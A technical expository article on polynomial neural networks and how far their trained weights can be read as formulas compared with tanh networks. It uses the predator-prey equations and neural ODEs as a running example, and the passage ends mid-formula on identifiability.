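# Polynomial neural networks that can be read as formulas, compared with tanh networks

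## Polynomial networks, tanh networks and what it means to read one

A polynomial network is a neural network whose output is a polynomial of its input: a sum of terms, each a number times some product of the inputs. Most neural networks instead pass their intermediate results through a fixed curved function, such as tanh, the hyperbolic tangent. Polynomial networks interest researchers who model physical and biological systems and, more recently, those who study the insides of language models, for much the same reason. After training, one can multiply everything out and write what the network computes as ordinary algebra. The claim is that a polynomial network therefore reduces to a short formula that a person can read, and that a tanh network does not. How true this is depends a good deal on what "read" means.

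A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x, and each unit in the layer computes a weighted sum of that list and adds a constant. The multipliers are the weights w and the constant is the bias b. Training adjusts both so that the network's outputs fit the data. In a standard network, each unit then applies an activation function σ to its sum, so the layer computes σ(xw + b). The next layer takes the result as its input. Tanh is an S-shaped activation function whose output stays between −1 and 1. It is almost a straight line near zero (tanh of 0.1 is about 0.0997) and flattens further out (tanh of 3 is about 0.995).

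Without activation functions, a network that only takes weighted sums is equivalent to a single linear function however many layers it has, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, as Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Π-nets*. A tanh network avoids this by applying tanh to each sum separately, while a polynomial network multiplies sums together.

The polynomial 3x²y − 2x + 5 has the terms 3x²y, −2x and 5, and its coefficients are 3, −2 and 5. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of input factors in any one term. Here it is three, because 3x²y contains x, x and y. A polynomial of degree two in two inputs can have up to six terms: a constant, x, y, x², xy and y².

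### The predator-prey equations and neural ODEs

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, and leaves it to the user to work out the quantity itself. The Lotka-Volterra equations, a classic model of predators and prey, are a convenient example. Fronk and Petzold (2022), in *Interpretable Polynomial Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, use them with these coefficients:

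dx/dt = 1.5x − xy

dy/dt = −3y + xy

Here x is the amount of prey, y is the amount of predators, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. Prey breed at a rate of 1.5 per head (1.5x), and meetings between prey and predators remove prey (−xy). Predators die off at a rate of 3 per head when there is nothing to eat (−3y), and the same meetings feed them (+xy). Each right-hand side is a polynomial of degree two that factors into two linear functions, since 1.5x − xy = x(1.5 − y) and −3y + xy = y(x − 3), so a network that multiplies linear functions suits them well.

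Suppose x and y both start at 1. Then dx/dt is 0.5 and dy/dt is −2, so after a tenth of a time unit there are roughly 1.05 prey and 0.8 predators. We can then compute the rates at the new point, take another small step, and repeat. A numerical solver does this with more careful steps. The equations assign a pair of rates to every combination of x and y. This assignment is the vector field, which we can picture as a small arrow at every point of the plane, showing where the system goes next. At x = 3 and y = 1.5 the arrow has length zero, so the populations do not change.

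A scientist often has measurements of x and y over time but no equations. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model for this situation, the neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). It replaces the right-hand side of the equations with a neural network that takes the system's current state and outputs its rate of change. A solver integrates that output over time to predict the system's states, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the predicted and observed states. The network has traditionally been a standard one, with tanh for instance, but the method doesn't require this. Fronk and Petzold use a polynomial network instead, so the trained model is itself a system of polynomial differential equations.

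### Having a formula and being readable

Fronk and Petzold call their polynomial networks "directly interpretable" and say that conventional networks are not, because of the complex arrangement of their activation functions. It is tempting to shorten this to "a polynomial network has a formula and a tanh network has none", but that is false. A tanh network has an exact formula too. With two inputs, two hidden units and one output, the formula is

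c₁ tanh(a₁x + b₁y + d₁) + c₂ tanh(a₂x + b₂y + d₂) + e

where training has fixed the nine constants. Larger networks have longer formulas, with tanh inside tanh, and they are just as exact. For the predator-prey data, Fronk and Petzold trained a tanh network with three hidden layers of 50 units each. If every unit outside the input layer has a bias, its formula contains 5,352 constants and 150 tanh functions nested three deep. The degree-two polynomial for the same data has twelve coefficients, six for each equation, and in the true equations only four of the twelve are nonzero.

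Both networks have formulas, so the difference must lie in what a person can do with them. Someone might want to do at least three things: trace a prediction by hand, give each part of the formula a meaning, and know what the model does on untested inputs. Lipton (2016) discusses the first two in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He criticizes papers for calling their models interpretable without saying in what sense, and argues that any such claim should start with a definition.

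A model has what Lipton calls "simulatability" if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. In the predator-prey example, computing both rates of change from the written-out polynomial takes thirteen multiplications and some additions. The tanh network needs 5,200 multiplications and 150 values of tanh. At ten seconds per multiplication, the multiplications alone would take more than fourteen hours for one arrow of the vector field.

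In the polynomial case, a person can trace only the rate of change at one moment. Forecasting the populations some way ahead takes many solver steps, which nobody would want to do by hand even with the true equations. Lipton allows for something like this by suggesting that simulatability may take two forms, one concerning the size of the model and the other the computation behind a single prediction.

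The other qualification is that only *small* polynomials have this advantage. Lipton argues that no class of models is interpretable as such, and that a linear model with enough inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same is true of polynomials, and with fewer inputs. A polynomial of degree three in 100 inputs can have 176,851 terms, and working out its value would take much longer than working out the nine-constant formula above with a table of tanh values. Later authors have kept the condition that the model be small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) places symbolic regression, the search for formulas that fit data, under simulatability on the grounds that it looks for parsimonious expressions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions to test whether people can work out the value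 of a formula in front of them.

*Giving each part a meaning.* Lipton uses "decomposability" for the property that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The predator-prey equations are a strong example because an ecologist can explain what the 1.5 means and could, in principle, measure it. It is hard to imagine anyone explaining what the weight between units 17 and 32 of a tanh network means.

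But this property does not come free with polynomials either. It requires inputs that mean something to begin with, and Lipton warns that even the weights of a linear model can be fragile. The association between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Polynomial coefficients depend on the choice of inputs in a similar way. Take the predator-prey system and measure both populations from their resting point, writing u for x − 3 and v for y − 1.5. The equations become

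du/dt = −3v − uv

dv/dt = 1.5u + uv

This is the same system with the same behaviour, and it is just as easy to trace by hand, but the breeding term has vanished. The 1.5 now sits in the predator equation and multiplies the surplus of prey, so a reader who took it for a birth rate would be wrong. Although the algebra guarantees that the terms are there, they may not correspond to separate processes in the world.

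Reading a model can mean knowing what it does on untested inputs, which is probably the sense that matters most to someone who has to rely on it. Tests cover the training region, which is the range of inputs in the training data, and perhaps a little more. Prediction beyond the training region is extrapolation. A written-out polynomial determines the model's output for any input, and a reader can often see the important part without computing much, because the terms of highest degree dominate far from zero. Suppose training leaves a stray 0.0001x³ in the prey equation. This term is negligible for x around 1, but at x of about 122 it is as large as the whole breeding term, and beyond that it dominates.

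The formula of a tanh network also shows that its output stays within fixed limits, since every tanh stays between −1 and 1. The true rates in the predator-prey system, however, grow without limit. The formula does not readily show how the network behaves just outside the training data, which is usually what one wants to know.

In *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) study this theoretically in an idealised case, extremely wide networks under a particular training regime. They prove that standard networks with ReLU (an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero) continue outside the data as straight lines. Polynomial networks can continue as curves of up to their own degree, although a curve of the right degree may still not match the target. They also prove that a degree-two network recovers a purely quadratic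 target everywhere if the training inputs include a point in both directions along every axis.

Knowing what a model will output is also different from knowing that the output is right. Lipton retells the case of a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have taken that treatment away. Someone reading the model can find the asthma term and object to it, but the term by itself does not explain the pattern.

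Lipton has one more category, "algorithmic transparency", which concerns whether one can prove that training reaches a unique solution. It does little to distinguish the two kinds of network, because gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights, trains both, and there is generally no such proof for deep networks.

### Interpretable by construction, or explained afterwards

A researcher with an unreadable tanh network can use a post hoc method, which fits something readable to the network after training. The alternative is to choose a model that is interpretable by construction, so that one reads the trained model itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for this alternative. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, and the original would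 be unnecessary. Any explanation that is a second model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may not have used race except through those correlations.

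The fidelity argument favours polynomial networks. Multiplying out a polynomial network's weights gives a formula that is the same function as the network, up to rounding, so one can throw the network away and keep the formula. A formula fitted to a tanh network has no such guarantee. Fronk and Petzold credit earlier researchers with recovering equations from trained tanh neural ODEs using SINDy, a method that looks for a sparse combination of candidate terms to match the rates of change. How accurately those equations describe the network depends on how good the fit is.

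Rudin asks for more than exactness. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or faithful to known structure in the domain. For structured data, sparsity often matters, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A polynomial with a thousand terms would therefore not be interpretable in this sense, even if it were exact.

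Lipton notes that post hoc methods have an advantage too, since they let one keep an opaque model without losing predictive accuracy, although their explanations can be plausible but misleading. Rudin replies that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. The predator-prey problem fits those conditions well, but it is much less clear that text or images do.

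### Where polynomial networks came from

*Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems* (Ivakhnenko, 1971) described the group method of data handling, an early layered network in which each unit takes two inputs and computes a quadratic with six coefficients. Regression fits the coefficients on one part of the data, and only the units that predict well on another part pass to the next layer. The degree of the polynomial rises with each layer. Ivakhnenko compared the procedure to plant breeding and demonstrated it on a model of the British economy. He already hoped to read answers directly from the polynomial, though surely nobody read the largest ones, which reached the sixty-fourth degree.

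Ghosh and Shin (1991), in *The pi-sigma network*, proposed a simpler design that computes several linear functions of the input and multiplies them together. Neither approach handled inputs of many dimensions well, according to Chrysos and colleagues, whose Π-nets of 2020 limited the number of weights and made polynomial networks practical for images and audio. Their goal was better performance, not readability. Practitioners often put activation functions back in to stabilise training, as Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Hadamard product in deep learning*, and the network is then no longer a polynomial.

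Fronk and Petzold placed a Π-net without activation functions in a neural ODE and wrote out the equations. A year later Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, arrived at a similar idea from language models. About two thirds of the parameters in such models are in layers whose activation functions prevent analysis with the tools of linear algebra. Sharkey proposed replacing these layers with ones that multiply two linear functions of their input. An ecologist can check a recovered equation against known mechanisms, and its inputs are familiar quantities such as prey and predators. Interpreting a layer deep inside a language model is harder because there is no true equation to compare with, and the researcher is also trying to find out what the inputs mean.

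## How layers that multiply build a polynomial

The network inside Fronk and Petzold's neural ODE is V1, the simplest of several Π-net designs. Besides weighted sums, it uses two operations. The Hadamard product multiplies two lists of equal length entry by entry, so (2, 5) * (3, 4) = (6, 20). A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output.

Let z be the list of inputs and hₙ the list of values in layer n. Each U is a table of weights, so Uz is a list of weighted sums of the inputs. C holds the output weights and b the output constants. The network computes

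h₁ = U₁z

hₙ = (Uₙz) * hₙ₋₁ + hₙ₋₁, for n = 2 up to N

output = Ch_N + b

Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020) give the same recursion in *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, their longer account of Π-nets. Every layer computes a new set of weighted sums of the input z and multiplies them by the previous layer's output, whereas in a standard network only the first layer receives the input.

The entries of h₁ are linear. The second layer multiplies each of them by another linear function, which gives degree two, and each further layer raises the degree by one. Without the skip connection, the lower-degree terms would disappear. A two-layer network could then produce xy but not 1.5x, and the prey equation contains both terms.

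Since hₙ₋₁ appears in both parts of the recursion, we can take it out as a factor:

hₙ = (1 + Uₙz) * hₙ₋₁

Every hidden unit is therefore a product of N linear functions. *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets* (2022) similarly unrolls the recursion into a single chain of Hadamard products. In a three-layer network, a unit with weighted sums u₁, u₂ and u₃ computes u₁(1 + u₂)(1 + u₃), which expands to u₁ + u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₁u₂u₃. The first three terms appear only because of the skip connections.

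This version has no biases inside the hidden layers, which makes some simple terms harder to build. Producing xy alone takes two units, one to compute x(1 + y) = x + xy and another to remove the unwanted x. A follow-up paper, *Bayesian polynomial neural networks and polynomial neural ordinary differential equations* (Fronk, Yun and colleagues, 2023), uses networks that do have biases. One unit is then enough, because a bias of −1 in the second layer cancels the skip connection, giving (y − 1)x + x = xy.

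### A network equal to the predator-prey equations

Two layers of two units can reproduce the predator-prey equations exactly, even without biases. Let z = (x, y), with x the prey and y the predators, and choose U₁ so that it passes the inputs through unchanged: h₁ = (x, y). Choose U₂ so that U₂z = (−2y/3, −x/3). The second layer is then

h₂ = (x − 2xy/3, y − xy/3)

Let C multiply the first entry by 1.5 and the second by −3, and set b to zero. The outputs are 1.5x − xy and −3y + xy, which are the two rates of change. With two prey and one predator the calculation runs as follows:

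| Step | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 1 |
| U₂z | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| (U₂z) * h₁ | −4/3 | −2/3 |
| h₂, after adding h₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Output, after multiplying by C | 1 | −1 |

At this point, the equations give 1.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 1 for prey and −3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = −1 for predators, so prey are increasing at the same rate as predators are declining.

In this network, even the hidden units make sense. The first computes x(1 − 2y/3), which is zero when there are no prey or when y is 1.5, the conditions under which the number of prey stops changing. But we chose the weights by hand, and training would not necessarily find them. If we double the first unit's weights in U₁ and halve its weight in C, the network computes the same function, and there are infinitely many such changes. The weight −2/3 is also not a coefficient in either equation. The coefficient of xy in the prey equation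 is −1, the product of 1, −2/3 and 1.5. Fronk, Yun and colleagues call the network "a factorized form of a polynomial", and one has to multiply the factors out to read it.

### Why the weights are stored as factors

Giving every coefficient its own weight, without layers, would be simpler, and it works well for two populations. The two degree-two polynomials have twelve coefficients in total, while the network above has fourteen weights and constants, so factoring doesn't reduce the number of parameters.

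The number of coefficients becomes a problem with more inputs. A polynomial of degree N in d inputs has (d + N)! / (d! N!) coefficients for each output. The table compares this number with the size of a V1 network that has ten units per layer, one output and no hidden biases.

| Inputs | Degree | Coefficients | Weights in the V1 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 91 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,001 | 411 |
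| 784 | 2 | 308,505 | 15,691 |
| 784 | 4 | about 16 billion | 31,371 |

A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. At four bytes per number, the 16 billion coefficients for a single output would take up about 64 gigabytes.

Factoring helps because a few weights in a product of linear functions determine many coefficients. Multiplying u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + … by v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … gives every pair of inputs a coefficient made from the u's and v's. With 784 inputs, 1,568 weights determine more than 300,000 coefficients. A layer of k units adds up k such products. This is a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, which writes a large table of numbers, or a tensor (a table with more than two dimensions), as a sum of k simple products. The network computes the k products directly from the input, so it never has to build the large table.

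The saving is possible only because the network cannot represent every polynomial. With four inputs p, q, r and s, no single product of two linear functions equals pq + rs, so that polynomial needs two units. A typical quadratic in 784 inputs would need several hundred units, and their factors would take up more room than the polynomial's coefficients. Factoring therefore saves room only if the function to be learned is a sum of fairly few products. Each of the predator-prey equations is a single product, but there is no general reason to expect other functions to have such a simple form.

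V1 reduces the number of weights further by using the same factors for several degrees. If each degree had its own factors, a polynomial of degree four would need ten tables of weights (one for the linear terms, two for the quadratic, three for the cubic and four for the quartic), but V1 needs only four. According to the 2025 survey by Chrysos and colleagues, the number of weights is roughly N²do without sharing and Ndo with it, where o is the number of outputs. Sharing also causes the awkwardness with xy, since a unit that produces xy from the factor x also produces x.

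### Other ways to multiply

Chrysos and colleagues describe two further recursions in *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*. One of them, called NCP, is

hₙ = (Aₙz) * (Sₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ)

where A and S are tables of weights. S mixes the hidden units between multiplications, so a unit need no longer be a product of linear functions. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the second bracket is just a standard layer without its activation function. NCP thus turns a standard network into a polynomial one by multiplying each layer by new weighted sums of the input. The other recursion, NCP-Skip, adds a skip connection to this. When Chrysos and colleagues trained all three designs to generate pictures of clothes and faces, the quality was similar. They regarded V1 mainly as a proof of concept and used the other two for most of their experiments. Fronk and Petzold had different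 needs. They tried a few polynomial architectures of their own before settling on V1, which worked best for them.

A network can also build a polynomial by raising each weighted sum to a power as its activation function. Squaring can multiply two inputs, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, but it needs two units to do the work of one Hadamard product. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study these networks as maps from weights to polynomials. They propose measuring an architecture's expressive power by the dimension of the set of polynomials it can reach, which may be smaller than the number of weights. For example, the two-unit predator-prey network has fourteen adjustable numbers, but each unit can be rescaled without changing the output, so the dimension is at most twelve. Chrysos and colleagues treat power activations as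 a special case of Π-nets in which all the factors are the same. In their experiments on compressing and reconstructing 3D shapes, products of different factors did better.

In all versions of the Π-net recursion, each layer raises the degree by one. The degree rises much faster when quadratic layers feed into one another, because each layer multiplies quantities that are already polynomials and so doubles the degree. Two such layers give degree four, three give degree eight, and N give 2^N. Ten quadratic layers reach degree 1,024, for which V1 would need 1,024 layers. Stacking layers this way uses few weights, but it makes the formula very hard to write out. Even with only two inputs, a polynomial of degree 1,024 can have 525,825 coefficients per output. Language models built from multiplicative layers stack them in the same way, so their formulas are also hard to write out.

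*Tucker factorisation.* The CP form pairs each linear function with one other, whereas the Tucker form multiplies every function in one set by every function in another and gives each product its own weight. A quadratic with three functions in each set then has nine products instead of three. The table of weights is called the core, and if only its diagonal is nonzero, the Tucker form reduces to CP, as *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (2023) explains. In *Tucker Decomposition for Interpretable Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Halatsis, Chrysos and colleagues (2024) built a polynomial network of this kind, TuckerNet, and compared it with CP-based networks on learning functions and differential equations. They consider it potentially superior, particularly when the number of weights is limited, but add that learning also depends on things other than the choice of factorisation.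 A drawback is that the core grows quickly with degree, and at degree four, three functions per set already make 81 combinations.

Tucker factors are also less suitable for reading directly, because one can mix the linear functions with each other and undo the mixing in the core without changing the polynomial. *Nonlinear System Identification via Tensor Completion* (2019) makes this point, calling Tucker parameters not identifiable, unlike those of CP. This would matter to someone who hoped that each factor stood for a mechanism, but not to someone who multiplies everything out, because all the equivalent factorisations give the same coefficients.

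*Horner form.* Matulić and Seršić (2026), in *Parameter-Minimal Neural DE Solvers via Horner Polynomials*, avoid factors altogether. Their network evaluates a polynomial in one variable t by the nested scheme known as Horner's method:

a₀ + t(a₁ + t(a₂ + …))

Each layer of a Horner network multiplies the running result by t and adds one weight. The weights are the polynomial's coefficients, so no expansion is needed. Unlike in Fronk and Petzold's task, the differential equation is already known, and the polynomial represents its solution over time rather than the vector field. For the equation x′ + 2x = 1, a Horner network with 10 trainable weights had a typical error of 0.0000046, while a standard network with 106 weights and an S-shaped activation had an error of 0.000085. Part of the advantage probably comes from the starting value, which the Horner network satisfies by construction but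 the standard network had to learn.

For two variables, Matulić and Seršić replace each coefficient with a polynomial in the other variable. They solved a heat equation with 45 weights, the number of coefficients in a degree-eight polynomial in two variables. The Horner form makes every weight readable but gives up the compression. With 784 inputs, it would again need the 16 billion coefficients.

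*All you need is SAMPAT* (Jayadeva and Aswani, 2026) introduces SAMPAT, a network that uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. The first layer takes logarithms of linear functions of the input, the second takes a weighted sum of these and applies the exponential function, and a third can add several of the results. Because a weight v on log(u) becomes the power uᵛ, the network learns the exponents as well as the factors. If all the exponents are positive whole numbers, the result is a polynomial; otherwise it may contain fractions and roots. In one demonstration, Jayadeva and Aswani fixed the exponents at one and trained the network on values of x⁴ − 19x³ + 121x² − 309x + 270. This polynomial is zero at 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the learned factors are zero at 2.01, 3.077, 4.978 and 8.934.

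Zero has no logarithm, and negative numbers have only complex ones. This would affect the predator-prey model, because its prey equation contains the factor 1.5 − y, which changes sign whenever the number of predators passes 1.5, as it does in every cycle. Jayadeva and Aswani allow complex numbers for such cases. In some tasks they also use complex weights, which they find often makes training easier. A Hadamard product doesn't need complex numbers here, because it can multiply negative numbers directly.

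### Keeping training stable

Products can get large quickly. In the predator-prey data, the prey population x starts at 1 and peaks at about 6.9. At that peak x⁴ is more than 2,200, so an error of only 0.001 in its coefficient changes the predicted rate by more than 2. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output (the gradient), and in a polynomial network this effect includes the product of all the other factors in the unit. Chrysos and colleagues warn that higher-order terms can make gradients unbounded. Tanh has a slope of at most one, so it never amplifies gradients in this way.

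A neural ODE makes the problem worse because the solver feeds the model's output back into the model. For example, the solution of dx/dt = x² starting from x = 1 reaches infinity after one unit of time. A half-trained polynomial network can do the same, but a tanh network cannot because its rates of change are bounded. Fronk and Petzold divide their predator-prey data into 199 short forecasts, each running from one data point to the next and lasting only about 0.05 time units. They say this makes training efficient, but it also gives a bad polynomial little time to diverge.

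Small initial weights also help. Fronk and Petzold drew the polynomial network's weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is 200 times the 0.00005 they used for the tanh network. The polynomial's coefficients still start out tiny because each is built from products of several weights. For degree two, each product has three weights, one from each of U₁, U₂ and C, and its typical size is about 10⁻⁶. For degree four, each product has five weights and a typical size of about 10⁻¹⁰. In the follow-up, Fronk and colleagues set the scale of the coefficients directly, choosing weights that put their initial values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰. In both papers, training starts from a model in which almost nothing changes, which the solver can handle without difficulty.

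However, the weights cannot all start at zero. If they do, a small change to any one of them still leaves a zero in the product, so the gradient is zero for everything except the output constants b, and the network never learns anything else. Very small weights cause a milder form of the same problem, because the high-degree terms learn slowly at first.

The user also has to choose the polynomial's degree before training. *Discovery of nonlinear dynamical systems using a Runge–Kutta inspired dictionary-based sparse regression*, which fits polynomial terms without a neural network, notes that these terms become numerically unstable as the degree increases. Between 0 and 1, for example, x⁹ and x¹⁰ never differ by more than 0.04, so they are hard to distinguish using slightly inaccurate data. The paper suggests trying several degrees and looking for the one at which the fit suddenly improves.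 Matulić and Seršić mention that high-degree polynomials also tend to oscillate near the ends of an interval. They divided the interval into four and trained a small Horner network on each part, which reduced the error at least tenfold but required 32 weights instead of 10.

With large networks and image data, the usual remedy is normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. Chrysos and colleagues used batch normalisation and instance normalisation, but only batch normalisation keeps the network a polynomial. It subtracts an average and divides by a spread, both computed over many training examples. After training these are fixed numbers, so one can absorb them into the weights. Instance normalisation computes the average and spread from the current input, so the network divides by something that depends on the input and is no longer a polynomial.

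For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Chrysos and colleagues also applied tanh to the quadratic part of each block, and even the image generators without activations between layers had a single tanh at the output. They had noticed that polynomial networks without activations may be prone to overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data). According to *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Π-nets work without activation functions but perform best with them, and the output is then only piecewise polynomial, which means the formula changes from one region of inputs to the next.

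## Turning trained weights into a written formula

Anyone who has the weights of a polynomial network can turn them into a formula with a short routine:

1. Copy the weights and biases into a computer algebra program. Fronk and Petzold use SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.
2. Run the network's recursion on the symbols x and y instead of on numbers.
3. Multiply out the brackets and collect like terms.
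4. If training used rescaled data, substitute the original variables and collect terms again.
5. Prune the formula, which means deleting the terms that do not seem to belong in it.
6. Refit the coefficients of the remaining terms to the data.
7. Test the result on data that played no part in the earlier steps.

The steps before pruning are algebra, so two people who start from the same weights will get the same formula, apart from rounding, and can check it by putting a few numbers through both the network and the formula. Pruning requires judgement about which terms to keep. Refitting is a calculation, but its result depends on that choice, and a test of the final formula covers only the conditions in the test data.

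The hand-built network for the predator-prey equations had exact weights. Training would more likely leave small errors. Suppose the first unit of the second layer ends up with the weighted sum 0.001x − 0.667y, when the exact one is −2y/3. The expansion for the prey equation is then

h₁ = x

h₂ = x(1 + 0.001x − 0.667y) = x + 0.001x² − 0.667xy

dx/dt = 1.5h₂ = 1.5x + 0.0015x² − 1.0005xy

With two prey and one predator, the network and the formula both give 1.005, while the true rate is 1. The term 0.0015x² is spurious, meaning that the true equation does not contain it. The algebra is exact, so the formula reproduces the network's errors.

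These errors can be much larger. Fronk and Petzold (2024), in *Training Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with Explicit Exponential Integration Methods*, trained polynomial networks on data from dy/dt = −10,000y. With 50 data points and a simple solver called backward Euler, the network expanded to −32,815y plus a constant of about 10⁻¹⁰. Backward Euler is inaccurate with steps this long, and −32,815 is the coefficient that makes its steps match the data. Pruning would remove the tiny constant and leave a formula whose one coefficient is more than three times the true value.

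Many networks train better on inputs of similar size. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, scale every input to lie between −1 and 1 and substitute the original variables at the end. If prey numbers run from 0 to 7, the scaled variable is X = (x − 3.5)/3.5. Substituting this into a single X² term gives 0.082x² − 0.571x + 1. Conversely, the single term 1.5x becomes 5.25X + 5.25 in the scaled variable. The predator-prey equations have more terms in scaled variables, so it makes sense to undo the scaling before pruning. Fronk and Petzold (2024) say that polynomial neural ODEs do not need rescaled data, in which case there is no scaling to undo.

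### Pruning by size and pruning by contribution

The obvious way to prune is to delete every term whose coefficient is below some threshold, say 0.01. In the example this removes 0.0015x² and leaves the right two terms. But at x = 1000 the deleted term is as large as 1.5x, and its coefficient also depends on the units. If we count prey in thousands, writing X for x/1000, the same equation becomes

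dX/dt = 1.5X + 1.5X² − 1.0005Xy

and the spurious term now has as large a coefficient as the breeding term.

The decision affects predictions. In the true equation, a prey population that starts at 1 and has no predators grows to about 1,000 after 4.6 time units. With the spurious term, it becomes infinite by then. If the term were real and its coefficient were −0.0015, growth without predators would be 1.5x(1 − x/1000), the standard model of a population with a ceiling, here 1,000. Deleting the term as negligible would then remove the ceiling.

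A better rule compares the terms' values on the data. *Balance-Guided Sparse Identification of Multiscale Nonlinear PDEs with Small-coefficient Terms* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for equations found by regression. It works on any list of terms, including one from a network. At each data point, the method divides the absolute value of each term by that of the largest term. A term's importance is the average of this ratio over the data. The method deletes the least important term, refits the others by least squares and repeats. When a deletion more than triples the mean squared error, the method restores the deleted term and stops.

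In the predator-prey data, x peaks at about 6.9, so 0.0015x² is never more than 0.7% of 1.5x and its importance score is below 0.007. The xy term is the largest of the three whenever there are more than about 1.5 predators. Changing the units does not affect these scores.

Dang and colleagues also show that real terms can have very small coefficients. In one of their tests, a wave equation, the third-derivative term has a coefficient of 0.000484, a third the size of our spurious one, but the derivative is large wherever the wave is steep. Their method kept the term and recovered the coefficients with an average error of 1.35%. SINDy and its extension PDE-FIND, which prune by coefficient size, did not find the right terms. In another test, their method recovered terms with coefficients of one millionth from a list of 121 candidates. *Weak SINDy For Partial Differential Equations* (2020) had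 already combined the two ideas by setting limits on both the coefficient and the term's size relative to the rate of change.

A term's contribution is measured only over the available data, so a real term can score low. On predator-prey data with x below 7, the real term −0.0015x² would also score less than 0.007. If the data were nearly perfect, deleting the term would raise the error enough to trigger the stopping rule, and the term would stay. If the measurements were accurate only to a few per cent, the term would probably be deleted, and the modeller would need data from larger populations or an ecologist who knew about the population ceiling.

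### Comparing fits, and refitting

Fronk and Petzold point out that spurious terms can also be recognized because their coefficients change from one fit to the next. They trained networks of degree two, three and four on the same predator-prey data. In the prey equation, the coefficient of xy came out as −1.000, −0.989 and −0.999. The coefficient of x², which should be zero, came out as 0.0000003, 0.0057 and 0.0002.

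*Ensemble-SINDy* (2021) turns a similar idea into a procedure. It fits many models to random resamples of the data, or to random selections of the candidate terms, and discards terms that rarely remain in the fitted models. One could do the same with a polynomial network by training it on several resamples and comparing the expanded formulas. This would not catch errors that recur in every fit, such as the coefficient of −32,815, which comes from the solver and the spacing of the data.

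The degree-three fit also shows why pruning without refitting is a mistake. At the starting point, x = y = 1, the full formula gives a prey growth rate of 0.4995, and the true rate is 0.5. Some of the coefficients are wrong by more than 0.01, but their errors nearly cancel at this point. Deleting the eight spurious terms without changing the other two gives 1.4827 − 0.9891 = 0.4936. The error is now about twelve times larger because the deleted terms had been offsetting the errors in the two that remain. Refitting ax + bxy to the data should bring a and b close to 1.5 and −1.

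*SMILE* (2026) describes a method that extracts formulas from another kind of network and refits all the constants after pruning for the same reason. The method then rounds coefficients close to simple values such as whole numbers or π. This is reasonable for many physical laws, but there is no particular reason to expect a breeding rate to be a round number.

Gao and colleagues argue that no single pruning threshold suits every problem, so they prune at a grid of thresholds, refit each result, and compare the candidates on held-out data. They then choose the shortest formula whose error is close to the lowest. On 40 noise-free problems, 24 of the chosen formulas reached the target accuracy, compared with 16 when they used a single mid-range threshold, and the typical formula had 36 operations instead of 56. On noisy data, the accuracy hardly differed. Their networks contain ratios of polynomials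 as well as polynomials, but the pruning problem is much the same.

### One set of coefficients, many sets of weights

Pruning works on coefficients because a polynomial function has only one set of them. If two polynomials in x are equal for every x, their difference is zero everywhere. A nonzero polynomial of degree N has at most N zeros, so every coefficient of the difference must be zero, and the two polynomials have the same coefficients. This also holds for several inputs if the polynomials agree over a whole region and not just along a curve. Two polynomial networks that compute the same function therefore expand to the same formula, even if their weights differ.

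The weights themselves are not unique, because we can rescale the hidden units, as in the hand-built network, or reorder them. A reader could allow for changes like these, but there can be others. Take a network that squares its weighted sums and adds the results. It can compute x² + y² from the units x and y, or from the units x + y and x − y, because

x² + y² = ½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)²

Someone who tried to interpret the hidden units would describe two different mechanisms for one function.

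Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, ask when reordering and rescaling are the only freedom left. They study networks with a power r as the activation function, so their theorems do not cover Π-nets in general. For a network without biases and with d₀ inputs, one layer of d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs, they prove that almost every choice of weights is unique in this sense if

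r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1)

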